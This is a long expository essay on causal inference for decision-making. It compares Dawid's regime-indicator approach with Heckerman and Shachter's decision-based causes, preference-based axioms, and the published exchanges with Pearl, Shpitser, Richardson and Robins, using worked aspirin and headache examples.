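The theorem requires no such assumptions for a variable without an indicator. The type of headache appears in the graph, but we don't have to define an intervention that turns an evening headache into a morning one. Similarly, a health service could draw its programmes as causes of people's BMI and BMI as an influence on their risk of death, with an indicator only for the choice of programme. As Dawid notes, Pearl's causal graphs in effect give every variable an indicator, so they need both assumptions for every variable. This gives each arrow a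 causal meaning. The extra assumptions are worthwhile for a scientist who could intervene on any variable, but for a decision-maker with one choice to make, they only support answers she will never use.

### Several decisions in a row

Suppose that a clinic tosses a coin to decide whether each patient takes aspirin at the start of a headache. After an hour the patient sees whether it has cleared, as it does in 60% of cases with aspirin and 40% without. She then decides for herself whether to take a further dose. What matters is whether she feels well at bedtime. The chances, which we suppose are the same whatever happened at the start, are:

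| After an hour | No further dose | Further dose |
|---|---|---|
| Headache has cleared | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Headache persists | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The further dose helps people who still have a headache but upsets some stomachs. In this example, 80% of patients whose headache persists take it, as do 10% of the others. Among patients who had aspirin at the start, 55% of those who took the further dose feel well at bedtime, compared with 82% of those who did not. This comparison is biased because those who took the further dose were more likely to still have a headache. Adjusting for the state of the headache after an hour corrects the bias. But the same adjustment would remove the benefit of the initial aspirin from the estimate, because that aspirin works by changing the state of the headache. Analysing both decisions therefore has to be done stage by stage.

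Write L₁, A₁, L₂, A₂, …, L_n, A_n, L_{n+1} for the observations and actions in order, ending with the outcome. Let σ be the regime, which is either idle or one of the strategies under consideration. A strategy here is the same thing as a policy in an influence diagram, and it may respond to what has happened so far. *Simple stability* is the condition that, for every i,

L_i ⊥⊥ σ | (L₁, …, L_{i−1}, A₁, …, A_{i−1}).

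The next observation may depend on everything recorded so far, but not on why people acted as they did. The joint distribution under a strategy s then splits into two kinds of factor:

P_s(all variables) = Π_i P(L_i | earlier L and A, σ = ∅) × Π_i P_s(A_i | earlier A, L up to i).

The first product comes from the records and the second from the strategy. Summing over everything except the outcome gives the *g-computation* formula, which Robins published in 1986.

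For the patients who start with aspirin, g-computation gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 if nobody takes a further dose and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 if everybody does. The best strategy is to take a further dose only if the headache persists, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Solving an influence diagram assumes that its probability tables stay the same whichever policy the decision-maker tries. Simple stability is the further assumption that the tables are also the same when nobody is following a policy, so the decision-maker can fill them in from records.

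Simple stability can fail if patients know something that the records omit. *Extended stability* is the same condition with the unrecorded variables, U₁, U₂ and so on, added to the observations:

(L_i, U_i) ⊥⊥ σ | (earlier L, U and A).

This is often easier to believe, but an analyst cannot use it directly because she has no data on the U's. Two common assumptions would justify dropping them. The first is that, given the recorded history, people's actions are unrelated to the U's, both in the records and under the strategies she is considering. People with the same recorded history then have the same distribution of U's in every regime, so simple stability follows. The second is that, given the recorded history, the U's do not help to predict the next observation.

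Dawid's own example uses a different reason at each stage. A patient's initial treatment X₀ is unrelated to a hidden characteristic H, which affects an intermediate response Z. The doctor's later treatment X₁ depends on both Z and H, but the outcome Y depends only on Z and X₁. The hidden characteristic therefore does no harm, and

P(y | F₀ = x₀, F₁ = x₁) = Σ_z P(y | x₁, z) × P(z | x₀),

where both factors on the right come from the idle regime. If H also affected the outcome directly, the formula would generally be wrong.

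Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the number of decisions grows. For every history that could arise under a strategy, the records must include someone who had that history and then did what the strategy prescribes. Ten rounds of a yes-or-no observation and a yes-or-no action produce over a million possible histories. No set of records will cover most of them well, so analysts have to assume a model that lets them borrow information from similar histories.

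Dawid's theorem covers only interventions that set treatments to fixed values, and he leaves strategies that respond to earlier observations for further work. Applying simple stability to these strategies assumes that the reason for a dose does not affect the outcome, but it may well do so if patients know the rule. If the rule is "take a further dose only if the headache persists", a patient who wants another tablet has a reason to report a headache, so a reported headache may predict a different outcome that evening than it would if the patient did not know the rule.

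### Grounds for believing the assumptions

Randomisation is the best reason to believe in ignorability. If a coin flip determines who takes aspirin, the flip is unrelated to the type of headache, so about half of the headaches in each group will be evening ones and the recorded rates will be close to 0.60 and 0.40. The flip is also unrelated to influences that nobody has thought of, which no list of covariates is guaranteed to cover. In the graph with a sufficient covariate U, randomisation removes the arrow from U to T.

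If patients can disobey the coin, it determines only their instructions. Each patient still decides what to take, so T* has to represent her decision, which may depend on her headache. The coin is then an instrument for estimating the treatment's effect, like the leaflets in the earlier example, rather than the treatment itself.

Randomisation also does not make the people in a trial resemble the person who has to decide. A trial might admit only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches. Dawid doubts that its result need apply to a woman of 20 with a severe headache, and he thinks arguments for extending results in this way are usually somewhat speculative. However, she may not need to be fully exchangeable with the men in the trial. If her chance of relief were ten percentage points lower than theirs with either treatment, the trial's figures of 0.60 and 0.40 would both be too high for her,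 but the difference of 0.20 would still be right, and that would be enough for her to choose a treatment.

Without randomisation, the argument has to come from knowledge of how people chose. Dawid gives the example of a doctor who allocates treatment according to his observations of each patient's health. If the analyst has those observations, he can reasonably suppose that nothing else about the patient influenced the choice. This argument is good when the doctor followed a written rule, and weaker when he may have noticed something he did not write down. It is weakest for something like aspirin taken at home, because nobody records why people take it.

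An adjusted estimate can still be useful when it omits an influence. Suppose that half of the evening headaches are severe, with a 0.1 chance of relief untreated and 0.4 with aspirin, and that the other half have chances of 0.3 and 0.6. The averages for evening headaches are still 0.2 and 0.5. If people treat 98% of the severe ones and 82% of the others, but the records show only the time of day, adjusting for time of day gives 0.60 with aspirin and 0.44 without. The estimated advantage is 16 points instead of 20, so the sufferer would still make the right choice. With a stronger hidden influence she might make the wrong one, and she could not tell from the records.

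Records can refute some of the assumptions in an augmented diagram, namely those about the idle regime alone. In the leaflet example, let p(t, y | z) be the proportion of households with leaflet status z in which people chose treatment t and had outcome y. If leaflets are unrelated to headache type and affect relief only through aspirin, then for each treatment t,

max_z p(t, relief | z) + max_z p(t, no relief | z) ≤ 1.

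The earlier leaflet figures give 0.65 for both treatments, so they satisfy the inequality. A result above 1 would have shown that the diagram was wrong. But satisfying the inequality is no evidence that people who choose aspirin respond like people who are made to take it, because the inequality uses no data from the forced regimes.

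## Defining causes relative to the decisions available

Dawid attaches regime indicators only to variables that somebody might set, and he describes each regime by a distribution. The decision analysts Heckerman and Shachter had already found another way to avoid assuming that everything can be set. Their mid-1990s paper *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines causes relative to a set of decisions, so a variable can be a cause with respect to one decision and not another. But they describe an action in more detail than Dawid does, by what it would lead to in every possible state of the world.

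### Acts, states and consequences

This way of describing actions comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his example from 1954, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. His possible *acts* are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The *state of the world* is whether the egg is good, and the *consequence* is what happens to him, such as a six-egg omelette or five ruined eggs. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all his uncertainty is about the state.

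The cook can discover the state by using the saucer, but in most problems nobody can discover it. The aspirin problem has two acts and two outcomes, so it needs four states: the headache would clear either way, only with aspirin, only without it, or in neither case. With m acts and k possible outcomes, there can be up to kᵐ states. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that a claim about which state is actual is usually a counterfactual.

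### What responds to a decision

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the decision-maker considers possible, it takes the same value whichever act she chooses. When she is deciding whether to take aspirin, the type of headache she has is unresponsive to her decision. Relief is responsive if at least one type of headache she considers possible would clear under one act but not the other.

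The main example is a physician who can recommend a drug or recommend against it. The patient then takes the drug or not, and recovers or not. That makes four possible outcomes for each recommendation, and so 4² = 16 states, of which the physician considers twelve possible:

| Type of patient | If she recommends the drug | If she recommends against it | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Takes it | Does not take it | Four: the drug helps, hurts, or makes no difference because he recovers anyway or never does |
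| Defier | Does not take it | Takes it | The same four |
| Always taker | Takes it | Takes it | Two: recovers or does not |
| Never taker | Does not take it | Does not take it | Two: recovers or does not |

In the other four states, the patient would do the same thing about the drug after either recommendation but would recover after only one of them. The physician rules these out because she believes that her words can't cure anybody except by changing what he takes. Recovery is then unresponsive to the recommendation *in states limited by* taking the drug. In general, write X[S, D] for the value of X in state S under act D. X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and any two acts D₁ and D₂,

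Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

A set of variables C is a set of *causes* of X with respect to the decisions if X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by C, and no smaller subset of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation is also a cause, since a variable can have several sets of causes.

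A patient's genes may affect both his obedience and his recovery, but they are not a cause of either with respect to the physician's recommendation, because they don't respond to it. They could be a cause if the physician were also considering gene therapy. The therapy need not be available, as long as whoever makes the causal claim specifies it. Heckerman and Shachter apply the same reasoning to whether sex causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that it does with respect to altering an embryo's chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery on a newborn. This approach is better than Holland's rule about manipulation, which would rule out the question.

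The definition also applies to the dispute about obesity. If dieting affects a person's risk of death only by lowering BMI, then BMI is a cause of death with respect to the choice between dieting and doing nothing. When the choice is between dieting and surgery, BMI alone is not a cause if some people would reach a BMI of 25 either way but would die only if they had surgery.

*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013) emphasises that a decision-maker can leave many associations unexplained. For example, a physician who can't change anybody's genes doesn't need to decide whether the association between genes and recovery is causal.

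### Unresponsive and independent

Unresponsiveness resembles the independence of an outcome from a regime indicator. It implies that the variable has the same distribution under every act, but the converse is false. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin toss, and the person tossing the coin doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so winning is independent of the bet. Winning is still responsive to the bet, because however the coin lands, the other bet would have had the opposite result.

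With a limiting variable, neither relation implies the other. Suppose half of all patients follow any recommendation and recover whether or not they take the drug, while the other half always take the drug and never recover. The recommendation doesn't affect anyone's recovery. Yet among patients who take the drug, half recover if the physician recommended it and none recover if she recommended against it, because then only the patients who always take the drug do so. Recovery is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation but depends on it given treatment.

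*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), first presented in 1994, claimed that the limited relation implies conditional independence. Heckerman and Shachter stated the opposite in 1995, using the example of a hidden factor that affects both obedience and recovery.

### Recommending, paying and dosing in secret

A decision is a *direct intervention* on a variable if the variable responds to it and everything else in the model is unresponsive to it in states limited by that variable. In other words, the decision has no effects except through the variable. The physician has several ways to influence whether a patient takes the drug, and they differ in this respect:

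| Decision | Direct intervention on taking the drug? |
|---|---|
| Recommend it | Yes, if her words affect recovery only through the drug |
| Pay the patient a little to take it | Yes, if the money is too little to affect his health |
| Pay him a lot | Perhaps not, because he may spend the money on better care |
| Give it to him secretly | Yes, if the drug has no placebo effect |
| Force him to take it | Probably not, because the force may itself make him worse |

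If the drug works only as a placebo, a patient may recover if he knows he has taken it but not if he is dosed secretly. His recovery then depends on how he came to take the drug as well as whether he took it.

An *atomic intervention* is a direct intervention on a single variable, with the options of doing nothing or setting the variable to any one of its values. Recommending the drug is direct but not atomic, because patients can ignore the advice. Pearl takes atomic interventions as a starting point and uses them to explain causes. Heckerman and Shachter object that we need to know some causes before we can recognise an atomic intervention. If somebody gives a man a fortune and tells him that it is stolen, whether this sets only his wealth depends on whether stolen money makes him less happy than honest money would, which is a causal question. Heckerman and Shachter instead define unresponsiveness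 first and use it to define atomic interventions.

Some sets of variables can't all have atomic interventions at once. An example is a gas in an insulated cylinder with a movable top. If the top can slide, putting weights on it sets the pressure, and the volume adjusts. Clamping the top at some height sets the volume, and the pressure adjusts. Pressure is a cause of volume with respect to the weights, and volume is a cause of pressure with respect to the clamp, but the top can't slide while it is clamped. An engineer choosing a weight can draw the arrow from pressure to volume without deciding which is "really" the cause. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that their theory covers only discrete variables, so the example is an illustration.

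### Moving the uncertainty out of the outcome

An ordinary influence diagram represents independence, so its arrows don't always show what a decision affects. In the coin example, a diagram with only the bet and the result needs no arrow between them, although the bet affects the result. In the example of the obedient patients and the always takers, a diagram that omits the type of patient needs an arrow from the recommendation to recovery, although the recommendation affects nobody's recovery. Anyone who infers an agent's incentives from such arrows can therefore miss an effect or assume one that doesn't exist.

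The repair uses *mapping variables*, where X(Y) gives the value X would take for each value of Y. In the physician's problem, the mapping variable for taking the drug as a function of the recommendation has four values: complier, defier, always taker and never taker. For relief as a function of aspirin, the four values are the four states.

A diagram is in *canonical form* if every chance variable that responds to the decisions is a descendant of a decision, and every chance variable that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. To construct one, the analyst gives each responsive variable a set of its causes and the corresponding mapping variable as parents. She then draws arrows among the unresponsive variables, including the mapping variables, wherever they are dependent. In the aspirin problem, relief becomes a fixed function of the treatment and the mapping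 variable, so all the uncertainty is in the mapping variable, which the sufferer can't influence. Ronald Howard developed an earlier version, *Howard canonical form*, in which mapping variables depend only on decisions.

Chance variables are harder to use as inputs to a mapping variable, as with recovery as a function of taking the drug. An always taker who recovers takes the drug after either recommendation, so nothing in the physician's problem determines whether he would have recovered without it. Heckerman and Shachter therefore define this mapping variable only if the decisions include an atomic intervention on taking the drug, which may be hypothetical. But canonical form never requires an intervention on every variable, because a responsive variable is always unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by the decisions themselves. The physician can therefore use recovery as a function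 of the recommendation instead.

If every variable has an atomic intervention, canonical form yields Pearl's structural equations, with mapping variables as the random disturbances. It can also require fewer probabilities than Pearl's form. Suppose a two-valued gene affects both obedience and the response to the drug, which are independent given the gene. Canonical form requires one probability for the gene and, for each of its two values, three for each of the two mapping variables, which makes 13 in total. In Pearl's form the gene is an input to both mappings, so each mapping has 16 possible values and requires 15 probabilities, for a total of 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

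Howard wanted to calculate how much information is worth. Before deciding whether to quit, a smoker can't find out whether she will get lung cancer, because the answer depends on her decision. But she could learn something about the mapping from smoking to cancer, for example from a test of how susceptible her lungs are. The value of knowing the mapping exactly is the most that any such test could be worth to her.

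This upper limit is a useful idea, but it can depend on facts that nobody can observe. In the version of the aspirin problem where the tablets also upset her stomach, at a cost of 0.15, the sufferer's expected utility is 0.45 with aspirin and 0.40 without. If she knew the mapping, she would take aspirin only for headaches that clear only with it. Let a be the share that clear either way. Her expected utility would then be

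a + 0.85 × (0.6 − a) + (0.4 − a) = 0.91 − 0.85a.

Knowing the mapping is worth between 0.12 and 0.46, depending on a, which can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Learning the type of headache, which she could actually test for, raised her expected utility to 0.475, so it is worth 0.025 whatever a is.

### States bring potential outcomes back

The unknown share a appears because a Savage state fixes what each act would yield. The ordinary aspirin diagram needs two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. The mapping variable has four values, so it needs three probabilities, and the third determines how the two potential outcomes overlap. Heckerman and Shachter note that converting a diagram usually requires extra probabilities of this kind. Their compliers and defiers are also the fixed types of patient that Dawid rejects as fatalistic. The assumption that a state fixes the outcome of each act is common among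 decision theorists. Schenone (2017) reports in *Causality* that Karni defines a state as a mapping from actions to outcomes.

Dawid can leave it uncertain whether a headache will go away, but a Savage state must specify whether it does. If street noise could prolong the headache, the state must specify whether the noise occurs and whether it would have occurred had the decision-maker chosen differently.

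The two approaches can therefore disagree about whether something is a cause. Suppose that half of all headaches clear with a new tablet, half clear without it, and nothing else we know about a headache predicts whether it will clear. The tablet may do nothing, or it may clear every headache that would have persisted and prolong every one that would have cleared. In the regime approach, relief is independent of the tablet in both cases, so the tablet is not a cause. For Heckerman and Shachter, it is a cause in the second case but not in the first, and no trial could distinguish the two. The bet on the coin is easier only because we have good reason to think the coin would have landed the same way whatever the bet.

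Heckerman and Shachter argue that they need answers only to limited counterfactual questions, which they say decision-makers find easy. To identify causes, the physician has to say whether recovery could ever differ between two acts when treatment does not, but she doesn't have to say how often. This defence is reasonable when she knows how an action works, as she does with advice that can help only by changing what the patient takes. It is weaker for the new tablet, where she could answer confidently without grounds. Heckerman and Shachter also concede that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions, and recommend canonical form for counterfactual questions. The regime approach is therefore the simpler basis for choosing an action, although their definition helps to state which decision a causal claim is about.

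### Causes inferred from preferences

Savage derived a person's probabilities from her preferences among acts. Some later authors have tried to derive her causal beliefs the same way, but they assume she can intervene on many more variables.

In Schenone's model, a *policy* sets any combination of variables, including all or none of them, and leaves the rest to nature. (This is narrower than a policy in an influence diagram, since it can't respond to observations.) The decision-maker chooses a policy and then bets on the variables that it leaves alone. His example is a person's ability, education and lifetime earnings. Education causes earnings if, once a policy has fixed ability, intervening on education changes which bets on earnings she prefers. His main axioms are:

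- Every group of variables contains at least one that no other member of the group causes.
- The causes of a variable remain informative about it. After setting some of them and observing others, she would still pay something to know the rest.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.

He also assumes that the model omits no common causes and that every combination of values has a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the three axioms hold if and only if a single directed acyclic graph represents both her causal beliefs and the independences in her beliefs under every policy.

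The graph alone is not enough to predict a policy's result from records. Schenone therefore adds a fourth axiom, that once the decision maker knows the values of all of a variable's causes, her bets don't depend on whether she observed those values or set them. Her beliefs under each policy then match Pearl's do-operator. The axiom plays the same role as Dawid's condition that the chance of relief for each type and treatment is the same in every regime. Like Dawid, Schenone gives each policy its own distribution and doesn't need to say how a single case would turn out under two policies. However, he needs a policy for every combination of variables, including one that sets a person's ability, which Dawid does not.

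The gas cylinder does not fit this model, because no policy could set pressure and volume independently. Schenone answers a similar objection about a car's speed, distance and travelling time by arguing that speed should not be a separate variable, since it is defined in terms of the other two. But pressure and volume are connected by a physical law rather than by definition, and an engineer may have good reason to include both.

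Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, restrict interventions to *endogenous* variables, those whose values the model explains. *Exogenous* variables come from outside the model, and the decision maker cannot set them. Which variables are exogenous depends on who is deciding. A central bank can set the interest rate, but a company deciding whether to borrow takes it as given. Actions may still be conditional on exogenous variables, as in "if the rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars".

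We can infer someone's causal beliefs from which interventions she is indifferent between. Suppose a central banker believes that a certain interest rate would lead to 4% unemployment. She should then be indifferent between setting that rate and setting it while also forcing unemployment to 4%, because forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. There are five axioms that her preferences satisfy exactly when they maximise expected utility under some set of structural equations, with probabilities for the exogenous variables. More than one set of equations may fit her preferences. If she didn't care whether unemployment was 4% or 5%, she would be indifferent to forcing either figure, so her preferences would not reveal which she expected.

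One of the axioms, *definiteness*, requires that after any intervention each remaining variable has some value that passes this test. Another rules out uncertainty about the equations, so all uncertainty must be about the exogenous variables. In the aspirin problem, an exogenous variable would therefore have to specify how each headache responds to both treatments, as a Savage state does. The sufferer's preferences would then have to cover actions such as "take aspirin only if this headache would clear with it and not without it". How highly she ranks that action can depend on the overlap between the potential outcomes, but nobody could observe her choosing it, because she can't check the condition before deciding.

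## Whether a decision-maker needs counterfactuals

A Savage state specifies what would happen to a headache under every available action. Dawid's 2021 paper doesn't use that information, and other researchers asked what he lost by leaving it out. The *Journal of Causal Inference* published three sets of objections in 2022 and 2023, and Dawid replied to each.

### Where the causal assumptions come from

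Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, judged Dawid's approach by his own ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. He agreed that a regime indicator takes Dawid's models up to the second rung, where they can be used for anything Pearl's do-operator can, such as working out which variables to adjust for. But they can't reach the third rung, which Pearl says is needed for finding the probability that a treatment caused an outcome, for much of *mediation analysis* (the study of how a treatment works through intermediate variables) and for personalised decisions.

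His main criticism, which concerned the second rung, was that records alone aren't enough to establish an independence that involves F_T. As with the fuel tank and its gauge, a graph with its arrows reversed may fit the same records but have different implications once we add F_T. An analyst who prefers one of the two graphs must already know which variables respond to which.

Pearl thinks that people store this knowledge as arrows showing "who listens to whom". He wrote that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still couldn't tell from a list of independences whether he had left out a symbol. He also wrote that he gave up regime indicators in the 1990s because they only clutter a plain graph that already contains the causal information.

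Dawid replied that he starts from a graph that already has indicators and never adds them to one that merely fits the records. He argued that Pearl also starts from a graph with indicators but doesn't draw them.

Pearl and Dawid agree about the substance. Pearl is right that causal judgement has to come first. Even Dawid's theorem about adding indicators to a graph of the idle regime depends on assumptions that an analyst can't get from the records. Habit partly determines which notation makes those assumptions easier to check. Arrows are quicker to draw, but writing out U ⊥⊥ F_T gives the analyst a specific claim to question, and she can leave out indicators for interventions that make no sense.

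Pearl also wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides without imagining that somebody moves the moon. Dawid doesn't claim that every cause is a possible action, but he finds "listening" an obscure metaphor. He suggests letting the regime indicator label different contexts instead of interventions. For example, if a clinical test has the same error rates in every hospital, the result is independent of the hospital given the patient's condition. The condition would usually not be independent of the hospital given the result, because the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the condition is in each hospital. Comparing contexts can therefore give some evidence of causal direction, even though nobody imposes the condition on patients.

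### Doing without an intervention on the mediator

Shpitser (2022), commenting on Dawid's paper, doubted that causal inference is mainly a way of helping people decide. Researchers run many trials just to establish a relationship, and governments or doctors may change what they do only after many similar studies. Dawid called this a fair point but said it applies equally to potential outcomes and to Pearl's graphs. In partial defence, he said that anyone who applies a study's findings elsewhere must assume that some distribution is the same in both places, and that his independence statements express such assumptions. When Shpitser asked why the approach was based on directed acyclic graphs, Dawid answered that it wasn't, since the algebra of extended conditional independence is enough and graphs are a convenience.

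Shpitser asked whether an analyst loses results by refusing to define some interventions. He tested this on the *front-door formula*, which can recover a treatment's effect when nobody has recorded the variable that distorts the comparison. Suppose that variable is headache type, and that people record whether their inflammation falls soon after they decide whether to take aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin affects relief only by reducing inflammation, and that headache type does not affect inflammation once the treatment is known. The usual derivation combines aspirin's effect on inflammation with inflammation's effect on relief, as if someone could set a person's inflammation directly.

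Shpitser derived the formula with a regime indicator for the treatment alone, and Dawid published another proof, which he had developed with Vanessa Didelez. If M is whether inflammation falls,

P(Y | F_T = t) = Σ_m P(m | t) × Σ_s P(Y | s, m) P(s),

where s runs over both treatments and everything on the right comes from the idle regime.

We can check this on the aspirin problem. Suppose inflammation falls in 75% of cases with aspirin and 25% without. If it falls, the chance of relief is 0.65 for evening headaches and 0.75 for morning ones; if not, the chances are 0.05 and 0.55. These numbers give the same overall chances as before for each type and treatment. If people again take aspirin for 90% of evening headaches and 10% of morning ones, the records show these rates of relief:

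| Treatment | Inflammation fell | Inflammation did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| No aspirin | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Average, weighting each treatment by its share (half) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The formula then gives 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 with aspirin and 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40 without it. These are correct, although the raw records show 0.52 and 0.56. The averaging in the last row works because inflammation is unrelated to headache type among people with the same treatment, so weighting the treatments by their shares restores the two types to their overall shares. The calculation doesn't require defining what it would mean to set a person's inflammation.

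Dawid was pleased to learn that the rules for calculating with interventions never require indicators beyond those in the question, though he wouldn't object to an artificial one if it made a calculation easier. Shpitser thought such restricted models were closer to how experts think about their subjects, but warned that it isn't obvious how to find these derivations in general.

### Splitting a node in two

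Richardson and Robins use potential outcomes but share Dawid's dislike of untestable assumptions. Their *single-world intervention graph*, or SWIG, represents the result of one particular intervention. To draw one for the aspirin problem, we start with arrows from headache type to both treatment and relief, and from treatment to relief. We then split the treatment node in two. The random half, T, keeps the arrow from headache type and stands for the treatment the person would naturally take. The fixed half, t, keeps the arrow to relief and stands for the treatment somebody imposes. We relabel relief as Y(t), the outcome under the imposed treatment.

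No arrow joins the two halves, since what a person was going to take has no influence on what she gets. But T is still connected to Y(t) through headache type, so her natural choice is evidence about how she would do under t. Observing the type blocks this path. The two approaches match as follows:

| SWIG | Dawid's model |
|---|---|
| Random half, T | Intention-to-treat variable, T* |
| Fixed half, t | Applied treatment when F_T = t |
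| Y(t) | Y in the regime F_T = t |
| T is independent of Y(t) | Y ⊥⊥ T* given F_T = t (ignorability) |

Each SWIG covers a single "world", so none contains both Y(0) and Y(1). The graph for t = 0 can still represent the 0.24 chance of relief without treatment among people who were going to take aspirin, and the 0.56 chance among those who weren't.

Richardson and Robins change Dawid's model to make the match exact. Dawid uses T* to justify his assumptions and then drops it, whereas they keep T* and drop the applied treatment, which T* and F_T already determine. They then need only distributional consistency and one condition per variable, while Dawid uses two extra conditions for each variable that somebody might set.

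Their work exposed a gap in Dawid's theorem about adding indicators to a graph. His proof assumed that if the outcomes don't depend on the first indicator given the second, and don't depend on the second given the first, then they don't depend on either. This inference fails if one indicator restricts the other. Suppose a doctor chooses between two operations and must later remove the stitches that belong to the one she chose. Each decision then reveals the other, so the outcomes don't depend on either decision given the other, but they can still depend on which operation she chose.

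Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, admitted the mistake with some embarrassment, since he had analysed the same fallacy himself in 1979. The theorem holds if analysts can combine the indicators' values freely. Richardson and Robins also give a weaker condition, that in any regime with interventions, analysts can switch at least one intervention to idle without changing the others. Dawid repaired several of their proofs and pointed out that they had also relied on free combination.

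### What the equivalence leaves open

Richardson and Robins think Dawid should go further and give the outcomes in all the regimes a joint probability distribution, since he treats T* as settled before any intervention and it therefore seems to be the same variable in every regime. Dawid compares the regimes to the values of an unknown parameter θ in a statistical model. A statistician who measures X doesn't define a separate X(θ) for every value of θ and then ask how these variables are correlated.

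Dawid has the better argument here. A person's intention can be the same fact in every regime because it comes before the intervention. That reasoning doesn't apply to relief, which comes afterwards. As before, many joint distributions of the two outcomes are consistent with the same chances of relief.

The equivalence therefore shows that an analyst can predict the results of interventions equally well with or without potential outcomes. It doesn't cover questions about Y(0) and Y(1) taken together.

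They also disagreed about whether T* has to stay in the model to rule out cases like the fraudulent supplement trial. Dawid replied that it doesn't, because an indicator refers to particular, carefully described interventions, and the rigged trial is a different intervention from simply taking the supplement. This reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the description, which the notation F_T does not show.

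### The effect on people who chose the treatment

Richardson and Robins also claimed that without T*, Dawid can't express the *effect of treatment on the treated*, the average benefit to people who take a treatment of their own accord. In the aspirin problem, this effect is 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28. For people who go without aspirin, it is 0.68 − 0.56 = 0.12, and since the groups are equally large, the average effect is 0.20. People who take aspirin gain more than average because most of them have evening headaches.

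In the notation of potential outcomes, the effect is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among the treated. This equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀ in that group, so it doesn't depend on the joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₀, and nobody has to compare both outcomes for the same individual.

Dawid gives two definitions from work with Geneletti that use neither potential outcomes nor T*. One requires a sufficient covariate, such as headache type. Aspirin adds 0.3 to the chance of relief for evening headaches and 0.1 for morning ones. Since 90% of treated headaches are evening ones, the average effect among treated headaches is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28.

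The other definition concerns a policy. Suppose that nobody could get aspirin before and it now goes on sale. The overall chance of relief rises from 0.40 to 0.54, the average of 0.52 and 0.56. Half of the sufferers take it, so the gain per person taking it is

(0.54 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.28.

This assumes that people who don't take aspirin do equally well whether or not it is on sale. The result is useful to a shop considering withdrawing aspirin, because only the people who now choose it would lose it. A clinic considering giving aspirin to everybody needs the 0.12 instead, because only people who now go without it would be treated differently.

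The same figures apply to the personalised decisions in Pearl's list. If a doctor learns that a patient was about to take aspirin, he can use 0.52 and 0.24 as her chances instead of 0.60 and 0.40. He predicts her outcome under each action from what he knows about her, as he would if he knew her age.

### Effects through one pathway

Pearl's objection is stronger for mediation. Suppose a headache tablet combines a painkiller, which reduces inflammation, with caffeine, which doesn't. An experimenter gives the tablet to people at random, and nothing else affects both inflammation and relief:

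| Group | Inflammation falls | Relief if it falls | Relief if it doesn't | Relief overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| No tablet | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

One way to study how much of the 0.45 gain comes from reducing inflammation is to imagine setting everybody's inflammation to the same level and comparing the groups. The difference between them, called the *controlled direct effect*, is 0.1 if inflammation falls for everybody and 0.3 if it falls for nobody. This involves two interventions and no counterfactuals, although someone has to specify how to set inflammation. However, it doesn't divide the 0.45 into a part that comes through inflammation and a part that doesn't.

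The *natural direct effect* requires counterfactuals. It compares taking no tablet with taking the tablet while each person's inflammation stays as it would have been without it. In symbols, the outcome in the second case is Y(1, M(0)). Nobody can observe this outcome for a single headache, because M(0) is the inflammation without the tablet and the rest of the expression assumes that the person took it. The usual formula gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50 as the chance of relief. The direct effect is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.20 of the total effect comes through inflammation.

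This calculation requires a *cross-world* assumption that how a person's inflammation would behave without the tablet is unrelated to how she would respond with it. Out of 100 headaches, 80 would clear with the tablet if inflammation fell, and 40 would clear with the tablet if it didn't. Without the tablet, inflammation would fall in 25 cases, which could include anywhere from 5 to 25 of the 80. The other 75 cases could include anywhere from 15 to all of the 40. Without the cross-world assumption, the chance of relief is therefore between 0.20 and 0.65, and the direct effect is between −0.05 and 0.40. These ranges stay the same even if an experimenter can set both the tablet and the inflammation at will.

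Pearl's structural models usually supply the missing assumption by treating the random disturbances of different variables as independent. Richardson and Robins reject this independence assumption because nobody can test it, and because it lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal. Their single-world intervention graphs (SWIGs) impose no cross-world assumptions.

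For this tablet there is a way out, which is to make a pill that contains only the caffeine. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser have called this kind of analysis an interventionist approach to mediation. Let F_P and F_C be indicators for the painkiller and the caffeine. The required assumptions are

M ⊥⊥ F_C | F_P and Y ⊥⊥ F_P | (M, F_C),

meaning that caffeine doesn't affect inflammation, and that the painkiller affects relief only through inflammation. With the new pill, inflammation falls in 25% of cases, and the chances of relief are 0.8 and 0.4 as with the full tablet, so the overall chance is again 0.50. This time it is a prediction about a product that somebody could manufacture. If a large trial of the pill gave 0.60, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

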